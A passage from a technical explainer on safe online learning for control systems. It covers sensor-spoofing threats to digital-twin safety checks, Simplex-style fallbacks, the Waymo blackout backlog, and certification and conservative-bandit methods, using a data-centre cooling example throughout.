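False readings can do lasting damage if the twin also uses them to correct itself. If they make low fan speeds seem to cool better than they do, the twin will keep overestimating the cooling at those speeds after the attack ends.

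*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on robots that use learned simulators to choose or check actions. Researchers have demonstrated many parts of an attack on a simulated check, but there is less evidence for the complete attack.

| Threat | What researchers have demonstrated | What remains an argument |
|---|---|---|
| False sensor data | Lasers can inject false readings into a self-driving car's perception system | False readings make a safety check approve a dangerous action |
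| False simulation inputs | Altered maps or object positions make a driving simulator generate plausible but wrong futures | The same attack defeats a check on a working vehicle |
| Altered rankings | An attack changes which predicted future a planner prefers | A check then accepts the dangerous choice |
| Corrupted updates | Poisoned data misleads classifiers, regression models and document search | Poisoned live data biases a twin in the attacker's favour |
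| Forced refusals | Altered images make a robot policy freeze | False data keeps a checked system on its fallback |

In the survey's main example of a deceived safety check, which is hypothetical, a sticker near a glass door leads a robot's simulator to predict a clear path. Liu and colleagues found no standard benchmark that measures how often such a check approves actions that turn out to be unsafe. Measuring this rate would require records of the prediction, the verdict and the outcome for each action, and the hall's log already contains them.

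*Authenticated telemetry* lets the twin verify who sent a reading and whether anyone changed it on the way. It would stop an attacker on the network from replacing 26 °C with 24 °C, but not one who cools the sensor itself, because the misleading value would then arrive in a genuine message. A second sensor in another place helps reveal this kind of tampering, provided the attacker cannot reach both. The operator then has to buy the extra equipment and handle false alarms when the sensors disagree without an attack.

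Security checks also take time. Hussain, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue for authenticating every interface in future mobile networks. They report that sending data to a remote security system takes 80–120 milliseconds, while some control tasks must finish within 1–10 milliseconds. The hall's hourly controller could wait that long, but a fast radio controller would need its security checks to run nearby.

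Protecting updates requires some data that the live feed cannot change. Liu and colleagues recommend keeping operating logs, human corrections and simulated data separate from trusted test records. In the hall, the stored trials used to retest each new version of the twin can serve as those records, and the engineer can restore the previous version if the errors grow. Limiting how much one update can change the twin would slow an attacker, but it would also delay the correction when a filter really clogs.

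The final check on outcomes needs its own source of data. If the false sensor also supplies the temperature after the action, the prediction can match the measured outcome while the machines overheat. Liu and colleagues therefore call for a monitor that is independent of the safety simulator. In the hall, this could be a simple thermostat on separate wiring. It would react only once the air was warm, so its threshold would have to be low enough to leave time to speed up the fans.

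An attacker may also want the check to reject safe actions. If the sensor reads 2 °C too high, the twin predicts 28 °C for a safe speed, and the hall stays on the old setting, wasting 72 kWh a day. Nothing overheats, so the attack can look like ordinary caution. The attacker may not need to falsify a reading, since late or missing data can stop the check from finishing. Hussain and colleagues make a similar argument about vehicles and power grids, where delaying or dropping a message may be enough to cause harm.

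An alarm for unusually long series of refusals would expose this attack, but heatwaves and sensor faults would sometimes trigger it too, and staff would have to investigate those as well. While they investigate, staff should not loosen the pass mark or bypass the check, because an attacker may be causing the refusals to make them do that. The hall can stay on its old setting for weeks and only use some extra electricity, but a system whose fallback is safe for only a few minutes needs another way to keep running.

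## Choosing what happens when an action is refused

The machine hall can fall back on its old fan setting, but many systems have no fallback this simple. Their controllers may have to repeat the last action, stop the system or ask a person, and each of these can cause an accident if done in the wrong state or too late.

### Four fallbacks

Suppose the computing load jumps while the hall is at 23 °C and the fans are running slowly. At that fan speed the air warms by 0.5 °C a minute, and the twin takes ten minutes to check a new setting.

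If the controller repeats the last action while it waits, the air passes 27 °C after eight minutes. Repeating an action is safe only if it was safe the first time and conditions change little before the next decision, so this approach suits slow systems better than fast ones.

Returning to the incumbent policy works here because faster fans stop the warming. Shamseldein's power grid also returns to its conventional controller. But the incumbent policy must still suit the system, which it may not if the operator has installed more machines since it last ran. It must also cope with states the learner has created. Years of records may show that the old setting keeps the hall cool when the air starts at 23 °C, but not that it can cool a fully loaded hall from 26.5 °C.

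A safe stop requires a state in which the system can remain without harm, and a safe way to get there. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that a car can stop in a safe place, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its equivalent is to circle in clear air. In the hall, stopping the fans would be disastrous. Stopping the machines would remove the source of heat, but customers would lose their service.

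A person may know something that is missing from the twin, such as that a technician has left a door open. Asking a person is safe only if the answer arrives in time and nothing goes wrong during the wait. An engineer's reply after 15 minutes doesn't help if the fans have been running slowly the whole time. The system therefore always needs another fallback while it waits, and in the hall that fallback is the old setting.

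### Switching while recovery is still possible

Hobbs and colleagues describe a car that is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no amount of braking can prevent the crash. A state is recoverable if the fallback, starting from that state, keeps the system within its limits from then on. For a car that can brake at a rate *b* and is a distance *x* from the wall, the highest recoverable speed is

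*v* = √(2*bx*).

A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop within 25 metres of road from a speed of at most 20 metres per second. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car covers another 10 metres first at that speed, so the controller has to switch to braking when the wall is still 35 metres away.

In the hall, suppose the fans need two minutes to reach the old speed and the air keeps warming by 0.5 °C a minute until they do. The last recoverable temperature is then 26 °C. If the controller reads the temperature once a minute, the air can warm by another 0.5 °C between readings, so the controller has to switch at

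27 − 0.5 × (2 + 1) = 25.5 °C.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the same kind of margin for controllers in general, based on how fast the state can change and how much time passes between the controller's decisions.

A simulated check should therefore test the fallback as well as the proposed action. With a pass mark of 26.5 °C, a check of the action alone could accept a fan speed that keeps the temperature within the limit but leaves no time to recover if the load jumps. To rule this out, the twin can simulate the proposed action, then the jump, then the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues require that the system stay within its limits throughout the fallback and end in a state where it can safely remain. Without the second condition, an accident could happen just after the simulation stops. The extra simulation adds delay, and a long one also adds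 prediction error.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on some F-16 fighter jets works this way. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up, and takes over when that path comes too close to the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn and the aircraft went into a dive. The system pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

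Switching too early also causes problems. In a 1995 study for the F-16 system, pilots flew towards the ground and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers aimed for the system to act only in the last 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible. One pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. Staff at the hall might do the same to a check that keeps interrupting unnecessarily.

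### The Simplex architecture

Engineers were backing up complex controllers with simple, trusted ones long before the current learning systems. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) presented the method as a way to introduce new control software while a system is running, and demonstrated it on a semiconductor manufacturing process. Crenshaw (2008) summarises Lui Sha's influential 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", in which a system switches between a part built for performance and a part built for assurance.

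In a Simplex system, a complex controller proposes actions. A decision module tests whether the system could still recover after each action, and hands control to a safety controller if it could not. When a learner's actions are first checked in simulation, the learner is the complex controller and the checking program is the decision module. Belter and Głąbowski stress that a twin can only predict what an action will do, so something else has to decide whether to allow it.

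Simplex suits online learners because engineers have to verify only the decision module and the safety controller. An online learner changes all the time, and Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers do not have to repeat this verification when the complex controller changes.

The fallback is the weak point. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects a system only from faults in the complex controller. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha add in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the system so much that the safety controller no longer works. For example, if one of the hall's fans breaks, the old setting may no longer move enough air.

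*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) removes the need to verify the fallback in advance and relies on checks while the system runs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that check whole sequences of commands and use a stored safe sequence if a check runs out of time. The hall could do something similar by approving each low fan speed together with a return to the old speed an hour later. If the next check did not finish in time, the controller would continue with the approved plan.

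### Handing a network slice back to its baseline

*OnSlicing* (Liu, Choi and Han, 2021) is an early example of a learner with a predictive switching rule. The learner tries to use as few resources as possible while meeting the service agreement of each network slice, a virtual network with its own share of a mobile network's resources. The baseline is a set of fixed rules that meets the agreements but uses far more resources.

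The learner made a decision for every 15 minutes of network time, or 96 a day. The cost of each period was the shortfall in service, so a video slice that promised 30 frames a second and delivered 20 had a cost of one third. The agreement allowed an average cost of 5%, which comes to 96 × 0.05 = 4.8 for the day. The system handed the slice to the baseline for the rest of the day when

cost so far + μ + η × σ ≥ 4.8.

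Here μ is the predicted cost of running the baseline until the end of the day, σ is the uncertainty in that prediction, and η sets how cautious the rule is. Suppose the cost so far is 3.9, μ is 0.5, σ is 0.2 and η is 2. The total is 4.8, so the baseline takes over. Without the uncertainty term, the total would be 4.4 and the learner would stay in control. The rule uses the baseline's predicted cost rather than the learner's because it tests recoverability, which here means whether the baseline can still finish the day within the agreed budget.

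Liu and colleagues compared the full rule with three altered versions on a small test network with smartphones. The figures are averages over the whole period of online learning.

| Version | Resources used | Violations of the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Full rule | 29.07% | 0.06% |
| No prediction: switches only once the cost exceeds the limit | 30.81% | 0.33% |
| No baseline | 29.64% | 2.94% |
| Prediction with large random errors added | 52.91% | 1.03% |

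Removing the baseline increased violations 49-fold and saved no resources. Removing only the prediction increased violations five- to sixfold, because the baseline then took over after the budget had run out.

The version with large prediction errors did worst overall. It used about as many resources as the baseline alone, which used 52.18% in a separate test, but broke the agreement more often than the version with no prediction. An operator who adopts such a rule should test the predicted cost of the fallback as carefully as the rest of the twin.

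Once learning had finished, the full system used 20.19% of resources with no violations, but reaching that point could take a long time on a real network. The learner discarded all results collected while the baseline was in control, since they did not come from its own policy, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that stopping exploration early may slow learning. Learning took up to 100,000 steps. At the test network's rate of one step every five seconds, that is less than six days, but at one step every 15 minutes it would be nearly three years. The delay would be easier to accept because the learner began by imitating the baseline, so it started at roughly the same performance.

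### Calling a cautious policy before the budget runs out

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, also track a budget, but their rule tests each action that the learner proposes. The fallback is a policy prior, a cautious policy trained beforehand in a simulator or from recorded data. At step *t*, the learner's action runs if

*C<sub>t</sub>* + *g<sup>t</sup>* · *Q*(*s*, *a*) < *d*,

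and otherwise the prior chooses the action. *C<sub>t</sub>* is the cost so far, *d* is the cost limit and *g* is the discount on later costs. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is a deliberately pessimistic prediction of the cost of taking action *a* in state *s* and following the prior from then on. The program calculates it in a learned model of the system and adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. In the experiments, the uncertainty was the amount by which several neural networks disagreed.

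Ignoring the discount, suppose the hall may spend ten minutes of a run above 27 °C and has already used four. The model predicts that a low fan speed followed by the old setting would add three minutes, and the penalty for uncertainty adds another four. The total is 11, which is over the limit, so the old setting runs. Later, data from similar speeds improve the model and cut the penalty to two minutes. The total is now nine, so the low speed can run under the same limit.

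The guarantee holds because there is always enough budget left to finish the run by following the prior. This is true at the start, and it remains true after each accepted action. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, the expected total cost stays within the limit in every run of the learning period.

The proof assumes that the system responds smoothly to changes in state and action, that random disturbances follow a normal distribution, and that the true system lies within the model's stated uncertainty. It also assumes that the prior is safe in every system consistent with the initial knowledge. If the prior comes from a simulator, someone must know a limit on the fidelity gap, so the simulator still needs testing. Because the method limits only the expected cost, individual violations remain possible.

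A second proof shows that total regret grows more slowly than the number of runs, so the average regret per run shrinks. As the model becomes more certain, the program has to call the prior less often. The training method also helps reduce these calls. When the learner practises in the learned model, each run ends where the program would call the prior, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of what the prior would earn from there. The learner therefore learns to avoid calling the prior whenever a better safe action exists. Without these early endings, it kept incurring high costs in two simulated tasks.

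Wendl and colleagues trained priors for five simulated tasks, changed how the simulated systems behaved, and let the learner continue. The learner stayed within the safety limit throughout learning in all five tasks, and earned at least about as much reward as any other method that met the limit. They then tested the method on a real remote-controlled race car, which made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Averaged over five repeats, the car had stayed within the safety limit by the end of training and was earning roughly twice the prior's reward.

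The type of fallback may also affect how fast a program learns. In a simulated navigation task, another method used a fallback that only braked the robot. This method kept the robot safe but learned more slowly than the method whose prior could already reach a goal. The two methods differed in other ways, so the braking may explain only part of the slower learning.

All these experiments reset the system after each run, which is impossible with a machine hall. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem.

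### What the hours on the fallback cost

If the hall spends 40% of its hours on the old setting, the average saving falls from 3 kWh an hour to

0.6 × 3 = 1.8 kWh.

This assumes the saving is the same in every hour. Suppose instead the learned setting could save 4.5 kWh in 40% of hours and 2 kWh in the rest, which still averages 3 kWh. If all the refusals come in the hours with the larger saving, the average falls to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 kWh.

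The old setting wastes the most when the best fan speed is far below it. The twin has the least data on those speeds, so refusals may well cluster there.

A better fallback reduces the loss. Suppose the learner has found an intermediate speed that uses 8 kWh, and months of operation have shown it to be safe under most conditions. If the controller can use that speed in every refused hour, the average saving is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6 kWh. The old setting should remain available as a second fallback for conditions that the evidence does not cover.

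### How a fallback can fail

A fallback can itself be dangerous. The designers of the F-16 system ranked "do no harm" first among its requirements, then "do not interfere", then preventing collisions. For example, the system must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could cause an accident. A fallback for a plant needs a similar list of situations in which it must not run, and an alternative action for each.

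A system can also switch repeatedly between the learner and the fallback, which engineers call chatter. Suppose the hall's controller speeds up the fans at 25.5 °C and returns control to the learner at 25.4 °C. The learner slows the fans, the air warms, and the controller speeds them up again a few minutes later. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such switching can wear out equipment and interrupt its work.

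One remedy is to use two thresholds, so that the learner returns only when the air has cooled to 24.5 °C. If the old setting cools the hall by 0.1 °C a minute, each switch to the fallback lasts at least ten minutes. Another remedy is to keep the fallback in place until a specified event. The F-16 system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a safe course, and OnSlicing keeps the baseline until the end of the day, which can be a long time. In one of OnSlicing's example days, a burst of poor video service triggered the switch at the 12th of 96 periods, so the baseline ran for the rest of the day, and resource use rose from about 20% to 35%.

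A single faulty sensor can make both the check and the fallback fail. If the F-16's navigation unit reported the wrong orientation, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore monitors the parts it depends on and does not act if one has failed. This is reasonable when a pilot can take over, but a learner often has nobody to take over from it.

In the hall, a sensor stuck at 23 °C would distort the twin's predictions just as a falsified reading does, and would also keep the controller from detecting that the air was too warm. The old setting has an advantage here because it is a fixed fan speed and needs no temperature reading, whereas a fallback that adjusted the fans using the same sensor would fail along with the check. Software can catch some faults by looking for missing signals and impossible values, but 23 °C is a plausible temperature.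 To handle this fault, the controller would also have to detect that the reading had not changed while the load doubled, and then run the old setting regardless of the twin's prediction.

### When many units fall back at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, designs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. In some cases a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for it before proceeding. The cars needed outside approval much as a learner behind a simulated check does, although the approval came from people rather than a digital twin.

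Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and added to congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. Some lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and answers began to take longer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic, so it overstates the effect of the failed lights.

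Video played at a city hearing showed fire engines and buses stuck behind the stopped cars, and staff had to move more than 60 cars by hand, according to Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). A Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" of obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, has long argued that the industry's definition of a safe stopping condition needs a minimum standard, citing cars stopped in live traffic lanes as the reason. Some of the cars also blocked each other, so the remote workers may have needed to free them in a particular order.

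This kind of queue can grow quickly. Suppose a fleet's remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute. The queue stays short at 35 requests a minute, but at 50 it grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to be answered. A test with a few cars, or a small power cut, would not reveal the problem.

The same event can also cut cars off from the people who are supposed to help them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut disabled mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Waymo itself blames the backlog rather than lost connections, but a car that cannot reach anyone still needs a fallback that works without a reply.

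Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out. Wang reports that cars in a region-wide power cut no longer have to ask for help at dark traffic lights. This shortens the queue by removing the check, so it is safe only if the cars handle dark lights well enough without help. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but Waymo does not say how many followed a confirmation from a person.

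Machine halls that share a twin server could have a similar problem. Suppose the server can run 100 checks an hour for 100 halls, but each hall needs two during a heatwave, so half the checks do not finish. If each hall's second check does not finish, all 100 can spend half of every hour on the old setting, which adds an average of 150 kW of demand when the electricity grid is already under strain. The operator can prepare by reserving some server capacity for such days and by first checking the halls where the old setting wastes most.

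## Learning safely without a faithful twin

The checks described so far need a twin that predicts the effects of new actions well enough to separate safe ones from dangerous ones. Engineers cannot build such a twin for every system. Without one, the operator can still let a program learn, but most of the evidence that a new action is safe has to come from the real system.

### When to give up on the twin

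*The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* names two common obstacles to building a faithful simulator: complex physical processes, and behaviour that depends on human psychology or biology. When its author suggested a simulator for a wireless network project, a collaborator objected that modelling how the radio beams reflect would be an immense research project in itself. A health app faces the second obstacle, since no equation predicts when a prompt will annoy a patient.

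Missing records cause trouble even when the physics is simple. Twins A and B of the machine hall matched the same data but made different predictions for lower fan speeds. A few cautious trials can show which twin is more accurate at those speeds. On other systems, each trial costs too much, or the system changes before the engineer has finished testing.

An engineer can check for this problem by taking several models that fit the records and comparing their predictions for a proposed action. If all the predictions are well below the limit, even a rough twin may be enough for that decision. If some are above the limit and others below, and no practical trial would narrow the range, a simulated check would be little better than a guess.

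A rough simulator is still useful for debugging. The engineer runs the whole planned procedure in it, from data collection through training to evaluation, then discards the resulting policy and keeps the procedure. This works only if the simulation has the same restrictions as the real system. If the real hall will supply one reading an hour for a month, the program should get only 720 simulated readings to learn from. Giving it a million readings, or letting it reset the simulated hall to any state, would hide problems that will occur in the real hall.

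According to the essay, students often need weeks or months to get a first working version of a standard algorithm on a new problem. It is much better to find a wrong sign in the reward or a misaligned log in a simulator than in a running plant. Success in a rough simulator shows only that the procedure can work somewhere. It does not show whether a particular action is safe.

### Certifying a candidate from the incumbent's runs

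Dejavu, Tangri and Calliess's method, uses recorded runs of the incumbent policy instead of the twin as evidence of safety. The procedure has six steps.

1. **Confirm that the incumbent is safe.** In the experiments, its own recorded costs had to show this with 97.5% confidence.
2. **Train a candidate in any simulator.** Training starts from the incumbent and penalises large differences from it. The program then freezes the candidate.
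3. **Reweight the real runs.** The program multiplies each recorded cost by the weight described earlier, which compares how likely the two policies were to take the same actions. It caps the weight, at about 2.7 in the experiments.
4. **Bound the candidate's cost.** From the weighted costs, the program calculates an upper bound on what the candidate would cost on the real system.
5. **Promote or refuse.** If the bound is within the cost limit, the candidate becomes the incumbent. Otherwise the program records another 32 or 64 runs and recalculates. It refuses the candidate when the data budget runs out, or earlier if success has become unlikely.
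6. **Test the next candidate.** After a refusal, the program can reuse the recorded runs. After a promotion it starts recording again, because the runs have to come from the new incumbent.

A learner cannot test a candidate policy on the same runs it used to train or choose that policy. If it revises its policy using this week's results, it must test the revision on other runs. It can learn from runs of earlier incumbent policies.

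The upper bound comes from a series of imaginary bets that the candidate is safe. Let *Y* be the weighted cost of one run and *m* the cost limit, both as fractions of the largest possible weighted cost. The program starts with a capital of 1, and each run multiplies it by

1 + λ(*m* − *Y*),

where λ is the size of the bet. If the candidate is unsafe, *Y* averages more than *m* and the bets lose on average. The probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With an error level of α = 0.01, the program promotes the candidate once the capital reaches 100. This holds at every moment of the test, which is why the program can recalculate after each batch.

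Suppose the largest possible weighted cost is 20 and the limit is 2, so *m* is 0.1. With the largest bet Dejavu allows, a run without cost raises the capital by 5.6%, while a run with the largest cost halves it. Even a candidate that never incurs a cost would need 86 runs.

### How many runs a certificate takes

A realistic candidate has some cost and therefore less slack, the distance between its real cost and the limit. Let *s* be the slack, σ² the variance of the weighted costs, *w* their range and Γ the headroom, which is the range minus the limit. Any betting strategy within Dejavu's rules needs on average at least

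2 ln(1/α) × max[(1 + σ²/*s*²)/κ, Γ/*s*] runs, with κ = (*w* + Γ)/(2Γ).

The best choice of a fixed bet needs on average at most

4 (ln(1/α) + ln κ) × max[1 + σ²/*s*², Γ/*s*] runs.

With a range of 20, a headroom of 18, a variance of 4 and an error level of 0.01, the bounds are as follows.

| Slack | At least | At most, with a well-chosen fixed bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 332 runs | 671 runs |
| 0.25 | 663 runs | 1,342 runs |
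| 0.125 | 2,242 runs | 4,790 runs |

Halving the slack from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the number of runs, because the headroom term is larger than the variance term. Below a slack of about 0.2, the variance term is larger, and halving the slack more than triples the number of runs. Choosing the best fixed bet requires knowing the slack and the variance in advance. Dejavu has to estimate its bets from the data, so it may need more runs than the right-hand column shows.

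If one run in the machine hall lasts a day, a candidate with a slack of 0.5 needs between 11 and 22 months of data. A better simulator can shorten that time by producing candidates with more slack, but the simulation lemma guarantees that slack only when the fidelity gap is very small.

### One error budget for every test

An operator who accepts a 1% risk in each of 100 tests could face a large total risk. Dejavu instead divides one total risk among all future tests, in fractions of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. Each new incumbent gets the next fraction, and Dejavu reserves part of it in case the first candidate fails.

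The experiments use a total error level of 7.5%, of which the first test gets 1.875%. If it refuses the candidate, the next two tests get 0.94% and 0.31%. If it promotes the candidate, its 1.875% passes to the next test, which then has 2.71%. This does not raise the total risk, because the test made no error if the promoted candidate is safe. If the candidate is unsafe, the failure has already happened, and the guarantee covers only the probability of any failure. During an unbroken series of promotions, the level rises towards 4.8%, so the tests never become impossibly strict.

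### Dejavu against three alternatives

Tangri and Calliess compared Dejavu with three other methods on three simulated tasks. In the first, a running robot earned reward for speed but incurred a cost above 3.21 metres per second. In the second, a robot had to reach a goal without entering any of 16 hazard areas. The third was a small frozen lake with icy tiles to avoid. The "real" systems were also simulations, with different settings from those used for training. On the lake, for example, a move succeeded 50% of the time in training but only 30–40% afterwards.

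CPO (constrained policy optimisation), which learned directly on the "real" systems, earned the most reward but often ran policies that exceeded the cost limit. Dejavu earned more than the two other safe methods, HCPI (high-confidence policy improvement), the older test that hardly ever changed its policy, and SPiDR, which trains against many simulators and runs each new policy without a test. Twenty repeats are too few to confirm Dejavu's 10% limit on unsafe policies, since even 20 without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of 14%.

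Dejavu also used a lot of data, averaging 9.57 million steps on the running task. That is about 9,600 runs of 1,000 steps, which would take 26 years at one run a day.

The cap on the weights further weakens the evidence. The average weight would be 1 without the cap, but it fell to 0.80 on the running task, 0.92 on the hazard task and 0.98 on the lake. The missing weight makes the estimate of a candidate's cost too low. If a fifth of the weight had been missing at every step of the running task, the estimate could have been too low by as much as 20, when the limit was 5. The policies were still safe in separate test runs, but the formal guarantee assumes that no weight is missing.

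Because the hall's fans run at a fixed speed, Dejavu has no low-speed costs to reweight. The operator could vary the speed at random within a small range, but first needs evidence that the range is safe. A safety certificate based on winter runs may still be wrong in summer, and drift can make it obsolete without any visible sign.

### Widening a safe region by small steps

Causal Online Learning, a method by Hammar and colleagues, gathers evidence about new actions by trying them. Instead of a twin, it uses real measurements and a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities influence which others. It does not need the equations that link those quantities.

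It begins with passive data. Suppose a low fan speed overheats the machine hall in 2% of hours with a light load and 20% of hours with a heavy one. If operators used that speed mostly under light loads, in nine hours out of ten, the log shows overheating in 3.8% of those hours. If half of all hours have a heavy load, using the low speed all the time would overheat the hall in 11% of hours. An engineer who knows that load affects both the choice of speed and the temperature can correct for it:

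P(overheating if the speed is set to *v*) = Σ P(overheating | *v*, load) × P(load).

The correction works only for causes in the log, so it could not have allowed for the unrecorded portable cooler.

The program uses the passive data to estimate each setting's probability of meeting the requirements, with an uncertainty around each estimate. It may then try only settings whose estimate, minus the uncertainty, still meets the required probability. If that is 80%, it may try a setting estimated at 95% ± 10 points but not one at 90% ± 20 points. Among the permitted settings, it picks the one with the most uncertainty per unit of trial cost. Each result also reduces the uncertainty for similar settings, which may allow the program to try more of them.

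This assumes that similar settings have similar effects. In the hall, a safe trial at an airflow of 8 would be evidence that 7.5 is also safe. But if the fans stall at 7.6, the trial at 7.5 could overheat the hall, and nothing in the earlier results would have shown the danger.

Hammar and colleagues tested the method on a small 5G network with virtual radio links. The causal graph had 220 quantities and 367 links between them. Statistical tests on 168 hours of passive data found no conflict with the graph, although such tests can miss a wrong causal link.

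One task was to find how much processor time each part of the network needed to keep its data rate above 5 megabits per second and its power use below 95 watts. The passive data covered only 0.6 to 1.0 cores, about 15% of the range under study, and starting from that data made little difference. The other task concerned the difference in load at which a busy cell should hand a phone over to its neighbour. For this task the passive data covered the whole range, and the method needed up to ten times fewer samples than a version without the data. Hammar and colleagues measured the benefit of the passive data by the number of unsafe trials needed to map the safe region.

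The comparison with standard safe reinforcement learning was run only on the simulated servers described earlier. At 15 seconds a trial, 60,000 trials would have taken more than 250 hours on the test network.

Some trials were unsafe, as the method allows. On the test network, it aimed for a 70% probability that the whole estimated region was safe, and a setting counted as safe if it met the requirements at least 80% of the time. An operator whose machines fail the first time they overheat would need much stricter values, and the region would grow more slowly. The method also performed worse when the system changed. When the load on the simulated servers rose over time, the average number of unsafe trials increased from about 6 to 20, and the estimated safe region shrank to a quarter of its size.

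### Letting a known default pay for exploration

Sometimes a poor trial causes only a loss of reward, such as wasted energy or missed sales. The operator can then limit the total loss and use a reliable default to make up for what is lost in exploration. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a company that wants to try new web pages but cannot let its revenue fall more than 10% below the current level at any point.

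A bandit problem is a repeated choice among several options in which the learner sees only the reward of the option it picks. Let μ<sub>0</sub> be the average reward of the default, μ(*i*) that of the option chosen in round *i*, and *f* the fraction the operator is willing to lose. The constraint is

μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(*t*) ≥ (1 − *f*) × μ<sub>0</sub> × *t*, for every round *t*.

The algorithm, Conservative UCB, repeats four steps.

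1. For each option, calculate a range that very probably contains its average reward.
2. Propose the option whose range has the highest upper end. This is the usual UCB (upper confidence bound) rule, which favours options that are either good or little explored.
3. Add up the lower ends of the ranges for all rounds so far and for the proposal, then subtract the required total.
4. Try the proposal if the result is zero or more. Otherwise use the default.

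This resembles a switching rule for a fallback, except that each round on the default also adds to the budget for later trials.

Suppose every fan setting keeps the machine hall cool, so only energy use matters. Each hour's score is 1 minus the fraction of 20 kWh it uses. The old setting scores 0.5 an hour. With *f* = 0.1, the required average is 0.45, so each hour on the old setting adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried setting might use the full 20 kWh and score 0, which would take 0.45 from the budget. The learner therefore has to run the old setting for nine hours before its first trial.

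### The added cost of caution

With *K* alternatives and *n* rounds, the worst-case regret of Conservative UCB is of the order of

√(*nKL*) + *KL*/(*f*μ<sub>0</sub>),

where *L* grows very slowly with *n*. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB. The second is the added cost of caution, which doubles if the operator halves the permitted loss. Because the first term grows much faster with *n*, caution accounts for a shrinking share of the total over a long run.

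A simpler plan is to use the default until the budget covers every loss that ordinary UCB might later cause. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the worst-case regret by about 1/(*f*μ<sub>0</sub>), which is 20 in the hall. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid added regret on the order of *K*/(*f*μ<sub>0</sub>) in the worst case, so Conservative UCB is close to the best possible.

A more detailed bound depends on how good the options are. Let Δ<sub>*i*</sub> be the gap between the average reward of option *i* and that of the best option, with Δ<sub>0</sub> for the default. The regret is at most

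Σ (4*L*/Δ<sub>*i*</sub> + Δ<sub>*i*</sub>) + 2(*K* + 1)Δ<sub>0</sub>/(*f*μ<sub>0</sub>) + (6*L*/(*f*μ<sub>0</sub>)) × Σ Δ<sub>0</sub>/max(Δ<sub>*i*</sub>, Δ<sub>0</sub> − Δ<sub>*i*</sub>),

where the first sum covers only the alternatives that are worse than the best option and the second covers all of them. The last two terms are the cost of caution. They disappear if the default is already the best option. They stay small if the default is nearly the best and most alternatives are clearly worse, because the learner soon rules those out and loses little in the meantime.

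These bounds show how the loss grows, but they are too loose to predict its size. In one of the paper's simulated problems, the default earned 0.5, the best option 0.6 and three others 0.4. Over 10,000 rounds with *f* = 0.1, the two caution terms come to about 5,400, even with the tighter of the paper's two formulas for *L*, whereas a learner that always chose the default would lose only 1,000.

The guarantee also assumes that average rewards stay the same. If the rewards of the alternatives can change in any way, the known bound for a similar algorithm has a caution term that grows with 1/(*f*μ<sub>0</sub>)². In the hall, this factor is 400 instead of 20. Wu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this.

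### Reducing unnecessary caution

Conservative UCB often stays on the default longer than necessary. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, traced much of this to the third step, where the program adds up pessimistic estimates for past rounds. A version that knew the true averages had almost the same regret as ordinary UCB, so the constraint itself added little regret.

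Their improved algorithm adds up the rewards it has received and makes a single allowance for chance on the total. It also considers every option that fits the budget before it returns to the default. In a simulated problem with ten options and a permitted loss of 5%, the first change reduced regret by 43% and the second by 12%. Together they reduced it by more than 51%. The researchers chose this problem because it showed the smallest benefit of the 70 they had simulated.

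An operator can also check the total less often. If only the monthly electricity bill matters, the learner may fall behind early in the month as long as running the default afterward would still bring the total up to the permitted level by month's end. In a 720-hour month with a permitted loss of 10%, the machine hall could spend its first 72 hours on settings that earn nothing, then run the default for the rest of the month and still reach 90% of the usual total. If the intervals between checks are sufficiently long, the regret bound no longer includes an extra term for caution.

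### When one bad outcome is too many

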